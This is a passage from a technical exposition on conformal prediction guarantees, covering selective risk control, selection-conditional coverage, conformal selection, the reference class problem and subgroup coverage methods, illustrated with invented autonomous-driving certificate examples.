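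One version of the method in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* computes its cutoffs once from n independent calibration items. It bounds the risk's numerator from above and its denominator from below, each with probability at least 1 − delta/2. If both bounds hold, their quotient bounds the risk. The bounds use Hoeffding-type inequalities, which add wide safety margins. With 100 candidate values for each of two cutoffs, a 70% acceptance rate and alpha = delta = 0.10, the method needs about 1,460 calibration items even if none has any loss. For yes-or-no losses, the exact binomial bound with the same search needs 110 accepted items, or about 160 in total.

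On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this version had an average loss of 9.5% to 9.6% among accepted images, just within the 10% limit. With 10,000 calibration images, the margins in the proof should have kept the average loss below about 8%, even with a single pair of cutoffs. The experiment therefore seems to have used a smaller correction than the proof requires, so its result may not test the theorem.

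*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, from June 2026, bounds three quantities at once with probability at least 1 − delta. The risk among accepted items must be at most alpha, and the acceptance rate must be at least a user-set minimum a. The certificate also gives a lower bound on the gate's *utility*, which adds a value for each accepted item and subtracts a penalty for each rejected one. The guarantee requires independent data split into three parts, one to train the model, one to fix the list of candidate cutoffs, and one to certify them. If no candidate meets the risk and acceptance requirements, the procedure reports that none is feasible.

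Its main technical step is to replace the ratio with an average. The risk among accepted items is at most alpha exactly when E[A(L − alpha)] ≤ 0. If the gate accepts few items, A(L − alpha) is usually zero and varies little, so a bound that uses the observed variance can be tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. The safety margin for the risk then grows like 1/√a as the floor a falls, instead of 1/a with Hoeffding's. At a floor of 4%, those factors are 5 and 25.

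The gain depended on the task. On COCO, an image-segmentation benchmark, the certificate could certify a range of acceptance rates 22 percentage points wider than a Hoeffding-based method could. On ADE20K, another segmentation benchmark, the loss was yes-or-no and the Hoeffding-based method did better. An issuer with a yes-or-no loss and no need for a utility bound has little reason to give up the simpler binomial approach.

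### When acceptance depends on other items

Some gates have no fixed cutoff. A fleet might send out the two drives with the largest predicted margins among four that are waiting, so whether it accepts a drive depends on the other three. Calibration drives have not gone through this selection, so they are not exchangeable with the accepted drives. If large predicted margins tend to be overestimates, the accepted drives will generally have larger scores than the calibration drives.

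*Confidence on the focal* (Jin and Ren, 2025) restores the symmetry by identifying the calibration units that the gate would also have accepted in the new unit's place. For an accepted new unit j, the method has four steps.

1. Take a calibration unit i and swap it with unit j, so that i becomes a new unit and j becomes a calibration unit.
2. Run the selection rule again on the swapped data.
3. If the unit now in j's place is accepted, put i in the *reference set*. Repeat this for every calibration unit.
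4. Compute the conformal threshold for unit j from the scores in the reference set alone.

The proof repeats the rank argument. We put the calibration units and unit j in a bag and hold the other new units fixed. As long as the selection rule ignores the order of the calibration units, acceptance depends only on which unit from the bag takes unit j's place. Before we know the gate's decision, each unit in the bag is equally likely to be in that place, so after an acceptance, each unit that would be accepted there is equally likely to be the one there. The accepted unit is therefore exchangeable with the reference set, which contains the other units from the bag that would be accepted in that place.

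In the fleet example, let the predicted margins of the four waiting drives be 5.0, 3.2, 2.1 and 0.8 m, so that the fleet accepts the first two. If a calibration drive took the place of either, it would be accepted exactly when its margin was above 2.1 m, the largest margin among the rejected drives. Jin and Ren prove that this cutoff works for any top-k rule. With nine invented calibration drives, the reference set is:

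| Predicted margin | Score | Accepted after the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 m | 1.8 m | Yes |
| 3.6 m | 0.3 m | Yes |
| 2.9 m | 1.1 m | Yes |
| 2.4 m | 0.6 m | Yes |
| 1.8 m | 0.2 m | No |
| 1.5 m | −0.2 m | No |
| 1.1 m | 0.1 m | No |
| 0.7 m | −0.4 m | No |
| 0.3 m | 0.0 m | No |

At alpha = 0.20, ordinary calibration uses the 8th smallest of the nine scores, 1.1 m. The reference set has four scores, and its threshold is the 4th smallest, 1.8 m. Using this threshold instead lowers the certificate for the drive with a predicted margin of 3.2 m from 2.1 m to 1.4 m. The smaller certificate has at least an 80% chance of being right given that the fleet accepted the drive. Using the smallest accepted margin, 3.2 m, as the cutoff would be a mistake, and would leave only two drives in the reference set, too few for a finite threshold at this alpha.

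If acceptance depends on calibration outcomes, the swap also requires the new unit's outcome, which is unknown, so Jin and Ren build a reference set for each possible outcome and keep each outcome that passes the threshold from its own set. The earlier gate opened only if at most one of 19 calibration drives had a negative realized margin. If exactly one did, and the new drive's margin were negative too, the bag of 20 would contain two such drives, and the gate could open only with one of them in the new drive's place. The reference set for a negative margin therefore contains a single drive, so the threshold is infinite and the certificate can't rule out a negative margin. It can do so only when all 19 calibration margins are non-negative, which happens in 1.4% of draws.

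The method works with any prediction model and any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration units. It requires the calibration units to be exchangeable with the new unit, given the features of the other new units. A very selective gate leaves a small reference set, which makes the intervals wide or infinite. The method can also take a lot of computation. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, the selection rule may have to run once for every combination of outcome, calibration unit and new unit, though top-k rules and several others have shortcuts.

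The swap is unnecessary if the gate treats the new item and the calibration items alike from the start. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* does this in its other version. To accept at least 70% of items with 150 calibration items, the method ranks all 151 items by confidence and accepts the top 106. If the new item is among them, the method calibrates on the other 105. The guarantee for accepted items is then exact under exchangeability, with no delta, but the method must recompute the cutoff for every new item. The theorem does not cover an optional search for the cutoff that gives the smallest prediction sets.

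The paper's formula for the total loss allowed among m accepted calibration items rounds (m + 1)·alpha up, but the guarantee requires rounding down. With 94 accepted calibration items and alpha = 0.10, rounding up allows an error probability of 10/95, or 10.5%.

New items may also arrive one at a time, with a gate that changes over time. Bao, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CAP*, choose a matching calibration set from past data each time the gate accepts an item. They prove selection-conditional coverage for independent data when the gate depends on the past only through its own earlier decisions, such as a cutoff that gets stricter as it accepts more items. They also give results for some gates whose cutoff is a statistic of past data. In one simulated run with a target miss rate of 10%, ordinary conformal intervals missed 20.95% of accepted outcomes and their method missed 7.62%. An older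 method that only tightens the error level of each interval missed 1.59%, but its intervals were far wider.

### Letting the procedure choose the batch

The methods so far calibrate after someone else has chosen the gate. In *conformal selection*, from Jin and Candès, the user instead sets the largest acceptable false discovery rate, alpha, and the procedure decides which of m new items to accept.

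Consider a company that wants to release some of a language model's answers without human review. People have graded n earlier answers as right or wrong, and a second model gives every answer a confidence score. For each new answer, the procedure computes a conformal p-value,

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with at least as high a confidence) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means few wrong answers looked this good. The procedure then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most alpha·k/m, and accepts the k answers with the smallest p-values.

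Suppose there are 199 graded calibration answers, 100 new answers and alpha = 0.10 (invented numbers). If 60 new answers lie above some confidence level, the rule can accept them when the p-value at that level is at most 0.10 × 60/100 = 0.06. That allows up to 11 wrong calibration answers above the level, since (1 + 11)/200 = 0.06. The rule effectively divides a joint error rate of 6% by an acceptance rate of 60% and checks that the result is at most 10%. Unlike the division alone, the rule comes with a proof that the false discovery rate stays at or below 10% even though the cutoff was chosen using the same data.

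These p-values have a weaker property than ordinary ones. They satisfy the joint bound P(p ≤ t and the answer is wrong) ≤ t, but not the conditional bound P(p ≤ t | the answer is wrong) ≤ t. Jin and Candès give an example in which the conditional probability exceeds 9% at t = 5%. Testing a single answer this way therefore gives only the joint guarantee. A batch makes the procedure useful because it provides an acceptance rate to divide by.

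The proof requires the data to be independent, or each new score to be exchangeable with the calibration scores given the other new scores. The definition of a bad outcome must not depend on the calibration data. On the HIV data, where accepting confident prediction sets had failed badly, conformal selection kept the false discovery rate almost exactly at its target. It also found many more active molecules than a Bonferroni correction, which requires every p-value to be at most alpha/m. In the example with 100 new answers, that limit is 0.001, but the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so the correction could not accept any of them.

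The user has to fix alpha beforehand. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) extends conformal selection to error levels chosen after seeing the data.

### What each guarantee leaves open

A guarantee for a batch can concern either the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted items that are unsafe, or the *false coverage rate*, which is the expected share whose stated set misses the outcome. Suppose an accepted drive has a certificate of −0.5 m and a true clearance of −0.2 m. The drive is unsafe, so it adds to the false discovery rate, but its certificate is correct, so it does not add to the false coverage rate.

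In the table, N is the number of accepted items, V is the number of those that are unsafe, and M is the number of those whose prediction set misses the outcome.

| Guarantee | Formula | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | P(accepted and unsafe) ≤ alpha | Every accepted item is unsafe, if the gate accepts few |
| Selection-conditional | P(unsafe given accepted) ≤ alpha | The gate actually deployed is worse than alpha, if other calibration draws make up for it |
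| False discovery rate | E[V / max(1, N)] ≤ alpha | Whole batches are unsafe, if others are empty or clean |
| False coverage rate | E[M / max(1, N)] ≤ alpha | Every set in some batches is wrong, or the sets are too wide to be useful |
| High-probability selective risk | P(R > alpha) ≤ delta over calibration draws, where R is the deployed gate's unsafe rate | Any unsafe rate at all in a fraction delta of the draws |

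The high-probability and selection-conditional guarantees don't imply each other. Suppose alpha = delta = 0.10 and a gate accepts equally often in every calibration draw. If its unsafe rate is 9% in nine draws out of ten and 100% in the tenth, it satisfies the high-probability guarantee but fails the selection-conditional one, because its average unsafe rate is 18%. If its unsafe rate is zero in half the draws and 20% in the other half, its average is 10%, which satisfies the selection-conditional guarantee, but it fails the high-probability one because the rate exceeds 10% half the time.

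Jin and Ren prove that selection-conditional coverage doesn't imply control of the false coverage rate either. For example, a gate might receive batches of nine items. Half the time, it accepts all nine and every set is correct. Otherwise, it accepts one item at random, and that item's set is wrong. Any given item is accepted with probability 1/2 + 1/18, and accepted with a wrong set with probability 1/18, so its chance of a wrong set given acceptance is 10%. The false coverage rate is 50%, because in half of the batches the only accepted set is wrong.

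A user who received only one accepted item from this gate would always have a wrong set. Jin and Ren's method can prevent this by also conditioning on how many items the gate accepted, keeping only the calibration units whose swap leaves that number unchanged. This also controls the false coverage rate, but it shrinks the reference set. A top-k rule always accepts the same number, so it gets both guarantees without this reduction. Conformal selection accepts a varying number, and for that case *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) bounds how far the false coverage rate can exceed its target.

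As with city thresholds, a fleet operator should ask for the high-probability guarantee, with the cutoff fixed before the fresh sample is drawn. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a reviewer who receives large batches and can tolerate some bad items in each.

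## How narrow a guarantee can be made

A passenger in a certified car wants to know about the current drive, but that drive belongs to many populations at once, such as drives in Singapore, drives at night and drives in the rain. Each population can have its own valid guarantee, and these guarantees can differ. Suppose the bound fails in 6% of Singapore drives and 14% of night drives (invented figures). If a third of all drives are in Singapore, a fifth are at night and one in fifteen is both, the bound could fail in anywhere from zero to 30% of night drives in Singapore.

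### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, which John Venn described in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). A single thing has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes, and an outcome can have a different frequency in each. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If nobody has statistics on night drives in Singapore, his rule doesn't determine whether to use Singapore drives or night drives, because neither class contains the other. Reichenbach accepted this and said the only remedy was to collect data on the overlap.

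Narrow classes also soon have too little data. With the shares above, only about 10 of 150 calibration sessions would be in Singapore at night, and restricting the class further to rain would leave too few for a finite threshold at alpha = 0.10.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also arises for theories that don't define probability as a frequency. He separates two versions of it. The metaphysical version asks what the probability of an event really is, and he dissolves it by treating every probability as conditional on something. A drive then has one failure probability given that it is in Singapore and another given that it is at night, and neither is the "true" one. The epistemological version asks which condition to rely on when making a decision, and Hájek concedes that this question remains open.

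One answer would be to look for a class so uniform that no possible further division changes the failure rate, but as *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* points out, nobody can verify this with finite data. The paper argues that statistical methods can still limit the problem when many predictions are made at once, even though they can't settle any individual case.

### Recognisable subsets

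Statisticians found the same problem in confidence intervals. In 1956, Ronald Fisher used the term *recognisable subset* for a set of cases that the user can identify from the data and in which the stated probability is wrong. Robert Buehler formalized the idea in 1959 with a bettor who sees the data and decides when to bet against the interval. In 1979, G. K. Robinson classified such betting strategies by strength.

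For example, suppose a sensor measures a distance twice, with independent errors distributed uniformly between −0.5 m and 0.5 m. The interval from the smaller reading to the larger one contains the true distance when the two errors have opposite signs, which happens 50% of the time. If the readings differ by more than 0.5 m, the errors must have opposite signs, so the interval is certain to be right. If they differ by less than 0.2 m, it is right only 11% of the time. Someone who sees readings of 10.0 m and 10.1 m shouldn't be 50% confident in the interval, even though it is right 50% of the time on average. A bettor who bets against the interval at even odds whenever the readings differ by less than 0.2 m will win in the long run, whatever the true distance is.

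In the sensor example, we can calculate which subset is bad. For a conformal guarantee, the bad subset depends on the unknown distribution, so someone has to find it in data. In Vovk's experiments with a spam filter, the allowed error rate was 5%. Averaged over eight random splits, the actual rate was 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for the rest. The messages with few dollar signs are a recognisable subset, since anyone can count dollar signs before knowing whether a message is spam. The error rate differed even more between spam (9.1%) and genuine email (3.6%), but a user can't recognise those groups at prediction time.

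### Coverage at a single point

A method with pointwise coverage would guarantee coverage on every subset defined by the features. Vovk uses an idea from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) to prove that such a method can't be useful without further assumptions. Suppose a method has pointwise coverage of at least 1 − alpha for every distribution of independent data. Then, for almost every feature value x that has zero probability of occurring exactly, the prediction set C(x) has infinite length in at least a fraction 1 − alpha of calibration draws. Its expected length is therefore infinite, which is how Barber and colleagues state the result.

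The proof compares two data distributions that can't be distinguished using the calibration data. Suppose a method is claimed to have 90% pointwise coverage, but for scenes in some region of the feature space, its intervals are at most 10 m long in 15% of calibration draws.

1. Shrink the region until it contains only one drive in 100,000. The chance that any of 150 calibration drives falls inside it is then about 0.15%.
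2. Imagine a second world that is identical outside the region. Inside it, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere on a stretch of 10 km.
3. The calibration data almost never reveal which world they came from, so in the second world the method still gives intervals of at most 10 m in nearly 15% of draws.
4. Such an interval contains the outcome with probability at most 0.1%. The method therefore fails for more than 10% of drives in the region, which contradicts its claim.

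The certificate is uninformative even though real clearances can't be arbitrarily low. In the second world, every drive in the region can instead have the same outcome, and the method has to cover that outcome whatever it is. Vovk uses this version of the argument for classification. With ten possible labels and 90% pointwise coverage, each label must be in the set at least 90% of the time, so the set contains at least nine labels on average. In the driving case, at least 90% of draws must produce a set that includes the lowest physically possible clearance. In those draws, the certificate is no higher than that minimum, so it gives the passenger no information.

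*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility another way, by rewriting pointwise coverage as marginal coverage over a different family of distributions.

The theorem doesn't rule out a guarantee for each feature value when those values recur. If the only known feature is the city, an issuer can calibrate on past drives in the same city. But a full description of a scene, with exact speeds and positions, practically never recurs. The theorem also doesn't imply that coverage at a given scene is poor. The second world is bizarre, and a good method may come close to 90% coverage at most scenes in the real one. But the issuer can't guarantee this without assuming that worlds like the second one don't occur.

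### Every subgroup above a given share

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − alpha in every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction pi of the population. Any set of feature values can define a subgroup. Under this requirement, coverage can fall below 1 − alpha only in subgroups smaller than pi.

There is a simple way to meet this requirement, which is to run ordinary conformal prediction with the error budget alpha·pi. If a group has share pi or more, then

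pi · P(error | group) ≤ P(error and group) ≤ P(error) ≤ alpha·pi,

and dividing by pi gives the claim. To get 95% coverage in every tenth of the population, the issuer needs 99.5% marginal coverage. This also works for a group that someone picks after seeing the results, provided that its share is never below pi, because the proof only counts errors.

Raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes intervals 43% longer when errors are normally distributed. It also raises the minimum number of calibration units for a finite threshold from 19 to 199. With 150 sessions and alpha = 0.10, the method can guarantee coverage only for subgroups that make up at least about 6.6% of the population, and at that limit the correction is the largest of the 150 scores.

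Chang and Ahmed's single-forecast results show how quickly this becomes impractical for driving. The 5% budget raised their correction to 3.66 m and cut the acceptance rate to 40.7%, but it guarantees 90% coverage only in subgroups that contain at least half of all drives. Calibrating each city separately needed a correction of at most 2.70 m, because the issuer had named the groups in advance.

A cleverer method could avoid this cost only if it knew something about the distribution, as Barber and colleagues show in their main theorem. Let L(p) be the shortest average length that sets with marginal coverage p could have if someone knew the true distribution. When no feature value has positive probability, any method that meets the subgroup requirement for every distribution has an expected length of at least

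the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of [(1 − alpha) / (1 − c·alpha)] · L(1 − c·alpha·pi).

The number c comes from a variant of the simple method that runs at the even smaller budget c·alpha·pi but occasionally returns an empty set at random. This shortens the sets very little on average. The fraction in front is never below 1 − alpha, and L grows with the coverage, so the expression is at least (1 − alpha)·L(1 − alpha·pi). For 95% coverage in every tenth of the population, no method can give sets that are more than 5% shorter, on average, than ideal 99.5% sets. With normal errors of constant spread, even that reduction is impossible, and the minimum average length is 5.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary 95% interval. The bound doesn't depend on the number of calibration units, so more data can't lower it.

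### Why large subgroups are so demanding

The proof depends on no two units sharing the same features, so a unit's features identify it. A subgroup can then be any set of units. One such set contains exactly the drives with the most surprising outcomes, although nobody could list them in advance.

Barber and colleagues draw a very long list of units from the true distribution, then suppose that all data are sampled from this list. The units on the list with surprising outcomes form a subgroup defined by features alone, so the method has to cover them at the promised rate. But a sample from such a long list almost never contains the same unit twice, which makes it nearly indistinguishable from a sample from the true distribution. The method must therefore cover surprising outcomes at the same rate under the true distribution.

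Even among the 10% of cases that the method is least likely to cover, it must cover at least 95%. Errors in that group can therefore make up at most 0.5% of all cases, which gives the 99.5% figure.

Barber and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the claim to a limited collection of groups fixed in advance, but the collection has to be simple. A passenger might ask only about similar drives, meaning those within some distance of this one in the feature space. If the space has at least 2n + 1 dimensions, where n is the number of data points, the same lower bound applies to any method whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data. With 150 data points, that is 301 dimensions, and a neural network's description of a scene can easily have more.

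### What smoothness buys

In all the impossible cases, a unit's features provide no information about nearby units. An issuer can rule these cases out by assuming *smoothness*, meaning that the distribution of scores changes only gradually as the features change. Calibration drives with features similar to a new drive's then provide information about that drive.

Suppose the only feature is the distance to the nearest road user, and the issuer assumes that changing this distance by up to 5 m changes the probability of exceeding any given threshold by at most 2 percentage points. If a threshold has 90% coverage among drives whose distance is within 5 m of the new drive's, it has at least 88% coverage at the new drive's distance. A wider window would contain more calibration drives, but the added ones would be less similar to the new drive.

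*Beyond Marginal Validity* (Conrad, Isaev and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a method that calibrates near the test point and keeps its marginal guarantee. With a window of width h, the loss of coverage from using dissimilar units is at most of order h^β, where a larger β means a smoother distribution. A second term shrinks as the calibration set grows. The bounds hold with high probability for the calibration set drawn, and they limit how much longer the prediction sets are than ideal ones. If the smoothness assumption is wrong, only the marginal guarantee remains.

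Other recent results make similar assumptions. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives a lower bound on coverage at one chosen point, which can lie at the edge of the data, and needs regularity only near that point. Vovk mentions that useful sets with pointwise coverage exist under the much stronger assumption that the data follow a linear model with normal errors.

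The main limit is the number of features. According to *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), the error in pointwise coverage shrinks at the rate

(log n / n)^(s / (2s + d)),

where s measures smoothness and d is the number of features. With s = 1 and ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data for one feature and about 4,000 times as much for ten. As with Duchi's bound for groups, an unknown constant keeps the formula out of a certificate. The paper keeps marginal calibration as its main method, partly because that works with any number of features.

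An issuer also can't confirm smoothness from the calibration data alone, since the score distribution could change abruptly in a region with no calibration drives. Abrupt changes are plausible in driving because a forecast may be accurate until a cyclist leaves the sensors' range and then omit the cyclist.

### Approximate pointwise coverage

Even without a smoothness assumption, the marginal guarantee limits how many drives can have very poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives such limits from standard inequalities. The simplest, Markov's inequality, implies that if the failure probability averages at most 10% over all scenes, at most 20% of drives can have a failure probability of 50% or more. Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance and can give a far tighter limit when coverage varies little between scenes, but the issuer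 needs to know something about that variation to use it. Neither inequality identifies the drives with poor coverage.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, strengthen this kind of limit without assuming smoothness. They use a *smoothed* failure rate, which averages the failure rate around a scene and gives nearby scenes more weight. An ordinary marginal guarantee bounds the mean of these rates. Lee and Ren instead bound the mean of their k-th powers by alpha^k, which penalises large failure rates more heavily. The smoothed rate is therefore at least t with probability at most (alpha/t)^k. At alpha = 0.10 and t = 20%, this upper bound is 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3.

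Lee and Ren's method controls the squares by using calibration units in pairs. Whether a single unit fails gives information only about the average rate. The probability that two independent units near the same scene both fail is the square of the local rate, so pairs can be used to estimate how large the squares are. Larger values of k need larger groups of units and far more data, and Lee and Ren recommend k = 2.

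In one of their simulations, the outcome was five times as variable in a fifth of the cases, and alpha was 0.20. If the model's average prediction were exactly right, ordinary calibration with a constant interval width would fail in about 7% of the easy cases and 72% of the hard ones. Lee and Ren's method gave wider intervals and lower failure rates across most cases. With a score that already accounted for the difference in variability, the two methods gave similar intervals. The guarantee is still weak for one passenger. Even with k = 2 and alpha = 0.10, up to a quarter of scenes can have a smoothed failure rate of 20% or more, and smoothing can hide a worse rate at the exact scene. (Lee and Ren also write that Barber and colleagues' subgroup requirement forces infinite width. That is true of pointwise coverage, but for subgroups above a fixed share the lower bound is usually finite.)

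Most other methods estimate how the errors vary with the features and then calibrate the result as usual. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes existing methods as approximations to one ideal threshold, the 1 − alpha quantile of the scores at each feature value. An issuer who knew that quantile would have pointwise coverage.

*ReCIRC* (Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold to each input while keeping a guarantee on the average loss, for any bounded loss. It uses separate data to estimate how the expected loss at each input depends on the threshold. Suppose these estimates suggest that a 10% failure rate requires a correction of 0.5 m in an easy scene and 3 m in a hard one. If the bound then fails in 13% of calibration drives, the method lowers the common target, say to 7%, and every scene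 gets a larger correction. The average guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor, but the guarantee for each scene depends on their accuracy. In all eight experimental settings, the method had the lowest average risk in the worst-off group among the methods compared. Its effect on the size of the predictions varied between applications.

With images, estimating the errors at every possible input is harder. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, reduce the input to two numbers, the classifier's confidence and a *trust score*. The trust score compares the input's distance to the nearest training examples of any other class with its distance to those of the predicted class. They chose this pair because ordinary prediction sets most often miss the true label when the classifier is confident and wrong. Their method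 aims for 90% coverage at each combination of confidence and trust.

Setting thresholds by confidence and trust score generally evened out coverage on four large image datasets. On a set of clinical photographs, it also improved coverage across skin types without using skin-type labels. These improvements are experimental results, and the method does not guarantee coverage for each skin type. It gives two images with the same confidence and trust score the same threshold, even though their chances of an error can be very different.

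## Overlapping and sparsely sampled subgroups

A drive can be in Singapore, at night and at a junction at once. Suppose, as before, that a third of drives are in Singapore and a fifth are at night, that a quarter involve a junction, and that these properties are independent. Then one drive in 60 has all three, so 150 calibration sessions contain 2.5 such drives on average, which is too few for a finite threshold at alpha = 0.10.

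The issuer can instead list Singapore, night and junctions as three overlapping groups and guarantee 90% coverage in each. That claim is much weaker. Only one night drive in 12 is at a Singapore junction, so the bound could fail on every one of those drives without violating any of the three guarantees. An issuer who wants to guarantee coverage for the combination has to list it as a separate group.

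### Using the largest threshold

Barber and colleagues give a cautious method for overlapping groups. The issuer computes a threshold for each listed group from that group's calibration scores, and a new drive gets the largest threshold among the groups that contain it. If the thresholds are 2.7 m for Singapore, 1.9 m for night and 1.2 m for junctions (the last two are invented), a night drive through a Singapore junction gets 2.7 m.

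For a short list of groups, the proof takes one step. Every drive in a group gets a threshold at least as large as the group's own, so the bound fails for that group no more often than it would with the group's own threshold, and that failure rate is at most alpha.

Long lists need more care. If the list contains every ball in the feature space, every drive belongs to some tiny ball with too few calibration units, and its threshold is infinite. Barber and colleagues therefore promise coverage only for listed groups with a share of at least pi, and drop any group with fewer than

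pi·n·(1 − √(2 log n / (pi·n)))

calibration units. With 150 sessions and pi = 0.2, that removes groups with fewer than 13 sessions. A group that is large enough to deserve the guarantee gets dropped by bad luck with probability at most 1/n. To make up for this, the method raises the rank in a group of N calibration units to ⌈(1 − alpha + 1/n)(N + 1)⌉, which limits the failure rate of the group's own threshold to alpha − 1/n. The two probabilities add up to alpha.

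Easy drives that share a label with hard ones get larger corrections than they need. A night drive in Pittsburgh gets a correction of 1.9 m, although Pittsburgh's own correction with the single forecast was 0.15 m. Barber and colleagues also include the whole population in the list of subgroups, so every drive gets at least the pooled correction of 1.43 m. An issuer who lists all three cities can leave the whole population out, because 90% coverage in each city already implies 90% coverage for the pool.

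The complexity of the list of groups limits how well the method works. Barber and colleagues measure complexity by the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. Balls in d-dimensional feature space have a VC dimension of d + 1. Picking out every subset of k points takes at least 2ᵏ groups, so five groups have a VC dimension of at most 2.

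If the VC dimension is far below pi·n/(log n)², the thresholds are close to those the same method would give with the true score distribution. With 150 sessions and pi = 0.2, that expression is only 1.2, so the theorem guarantees little even for five groups. With 10,000 sessions and pi = 0.1, it is about 12. The largest threshold can also be hard to compute when the list is long, and Barber and colleagues leave that problem open.

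### Fitting all the thresholds together

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give each listed group a coefficient and set a drive's threshold to the sum of the coefficients of the groups that contain it. If the coefficients are 0.9 m for all drives, 1.0 m for Singapore and 0.5 m for night, a night drive in Singapore gets a threshold of 2.4 m.

*Quantile regression* fits the coefficients by minimising the *pinball loss*. For a threshold θ and a score S, this loss is (1 − alpha)(S − θ) if S is at least θ, and alpha(θ − S) otherwise. At alpha = 0.10, a threshold that is 1 m too low adds nine times as much loss as one that is 1 m too high. The single threshold with the smallest total loss is therefore a 90% quantile of the scores.

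The method has five steps.

1. List the groups before looking at any score, using only features known at planning time.
2. Take a new drive and guess its score.
3. Fit the coefficients by minimising the total pinball loss over the n calibration drives and the new drive with its guessed score.
4. Keep the guess if it is no larger than the fitted threshold for the new drive.
5. Repeat with other guesses, and use the largest one kept as the new drive's threshold.

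If "all drives" is the only group, this reproduces ordinary split conformal prediction. Trying every guess is unnecessary, because once one is too large, all larger ones are too. Gibbs and colleagues also give a shortcut that updates an existing fit for each new drive, so most of the computation is a single regression on the calibration set.

To see why this gives coverage in every listed group, suppose the guess equals the true score, and raise one group's coefficient by a tiny amount ε. Each drive in the group whose score is at or below its threshold adds alpha·ε to the loss. Each drive in the group whose score is above its threshold removes (1 − alpha)·ε. The coefficients already minimise the loss, so the total can't fall, and therefore

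alpha × (number at or below) ≥ (1 − alpha) × (number above).

Rearranging shows that at most a fraction alpha of the group's drives have scores above their thresholds. The same argument works for every listed group because each has its own coefficient. The fit uses the new drive in the same way as the calibration drives, so if the new drive is in the group, it is equally likely to be any of the group's drives. Its score therefore exceeds its threshold with probability at most alpha.

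Lowering the coefficient gives a limit in the other direction. For independent draws with continuous scores, coverage in a group with share pi is at most

1 − alpha + K / ((n + 1)·pi),

where K is the number of listed groups. Suppose the list contains the three cities, night and junctions. With 150 calibration drives, Singapore's coverage could be anywhere from 90% to 99.9%, so its correction may be much larger than necessary. With 1,500 drives, the coverage is at most 91%. The list also can't grow without limit. Once the regression has as many independent coefficients as drives to fit, it can match every score exactly, and the threshold is infinite.

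### What randomisation adds

Coverage exceeds 1 − alpha because some scores lie exactly on their fitted thresholds, and the method counts these as covered. Gibbs and colleagues also offer a randomised version that only sometimes keeps a guess whose score lies on the threshold. This makes coverage exactly 1 − alpha in every listed group, even when scores take only a few values.

With a single group of five drives and alpha = 0.10, the ordinary threshold is always infinite. The randomised threshold is infinite 40% of the time and equal to the largest score the other 60%, so coverage is 0.4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 90%. But a passenger who receives a finite certificate has coverage of only 5/6, or about 83%. Two runs on the same drive can also give different certificates. For a safety bound, the ordinary threshold is the better choice.

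### A two-group overlap in numbers

Suppose scores are uniformly distributed between zero and a maximum that depends on the city and time of day, and the issuer has plenty of data. The listed groups are all drives, drives in Singapore and drives at night. The table gives each method's correction at alpha = 0.10, with the resulting failure rate in brackets. All figures are invented.

| Drives | Share | Maximum score | Separate threshold per combination | Largest threshold | Joint regression |
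|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, other cities | 40% | 1.0 m | 0.90 m (10%) | 1.94 m (0%) | 0.87 m (12.8%) |
| Day, Singapore | 20% | 2.0 m | 1.80 m (10%) | 2.80 m (0%) | 1.91 m (4.4%) |
| Night, other cities | 20% | 2.0 m | 1.80 m (10%) | 2.80 m (0%) | 1.91 m (4.4%) |
| Night, Singapore | 20% | 3.5 m | 3.15 m (10%) | 2.80 m (20%) | 2.95 m (15.6%) |
| Average correction | | | 1.71 m | 2.46 m | 1.70 m |

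The bound fails in 10% of all Singapore drives with either the largest threshold or the regression. With the largest threshold, this is the average of 0% by day and 20% at night. With the regression, it is the average of 4.4% by day and 15.6% at night. The same holds for night drives as a whole. The regression's average correction is 75 cm smaller because it can give easy drives a small correction.

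Neither method brings the failure rate for night drives in Singapore down to 10%. Those drives are harder than the sum of a Singapore effect and a night effect would suggest, and the regression can only add the two effects. Separate thresholds for each combination do bring it down to 10%, with almost the same average correction as the regression, so they are the better choice when every combination has enough data.

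The regression can give a finite threshold for a night drive in Singapore even if the calibration set contains none. At alpha = 0.10, nine day drives in Singapore, nine night drives elsewhere and one day drive elsewhere are enough. The guarantees for Singapore and for night still hold, but the certificate for such a drive depends on the assumption that the effects of Singapore and night are additive.

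Coverage can also improve for subgroups that are not listed in the calibration method. Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates with 650 calibration communities, and set the thresholds using a regression that included the percentage of residents in each of four racial groups. The regression had no separate coefficient for communities in the top tenth for one of these percentages, but coverage there was better than with pooled calibration. This improvement was observed in the experiment and is not guaranteed.

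### One regression for all new drives

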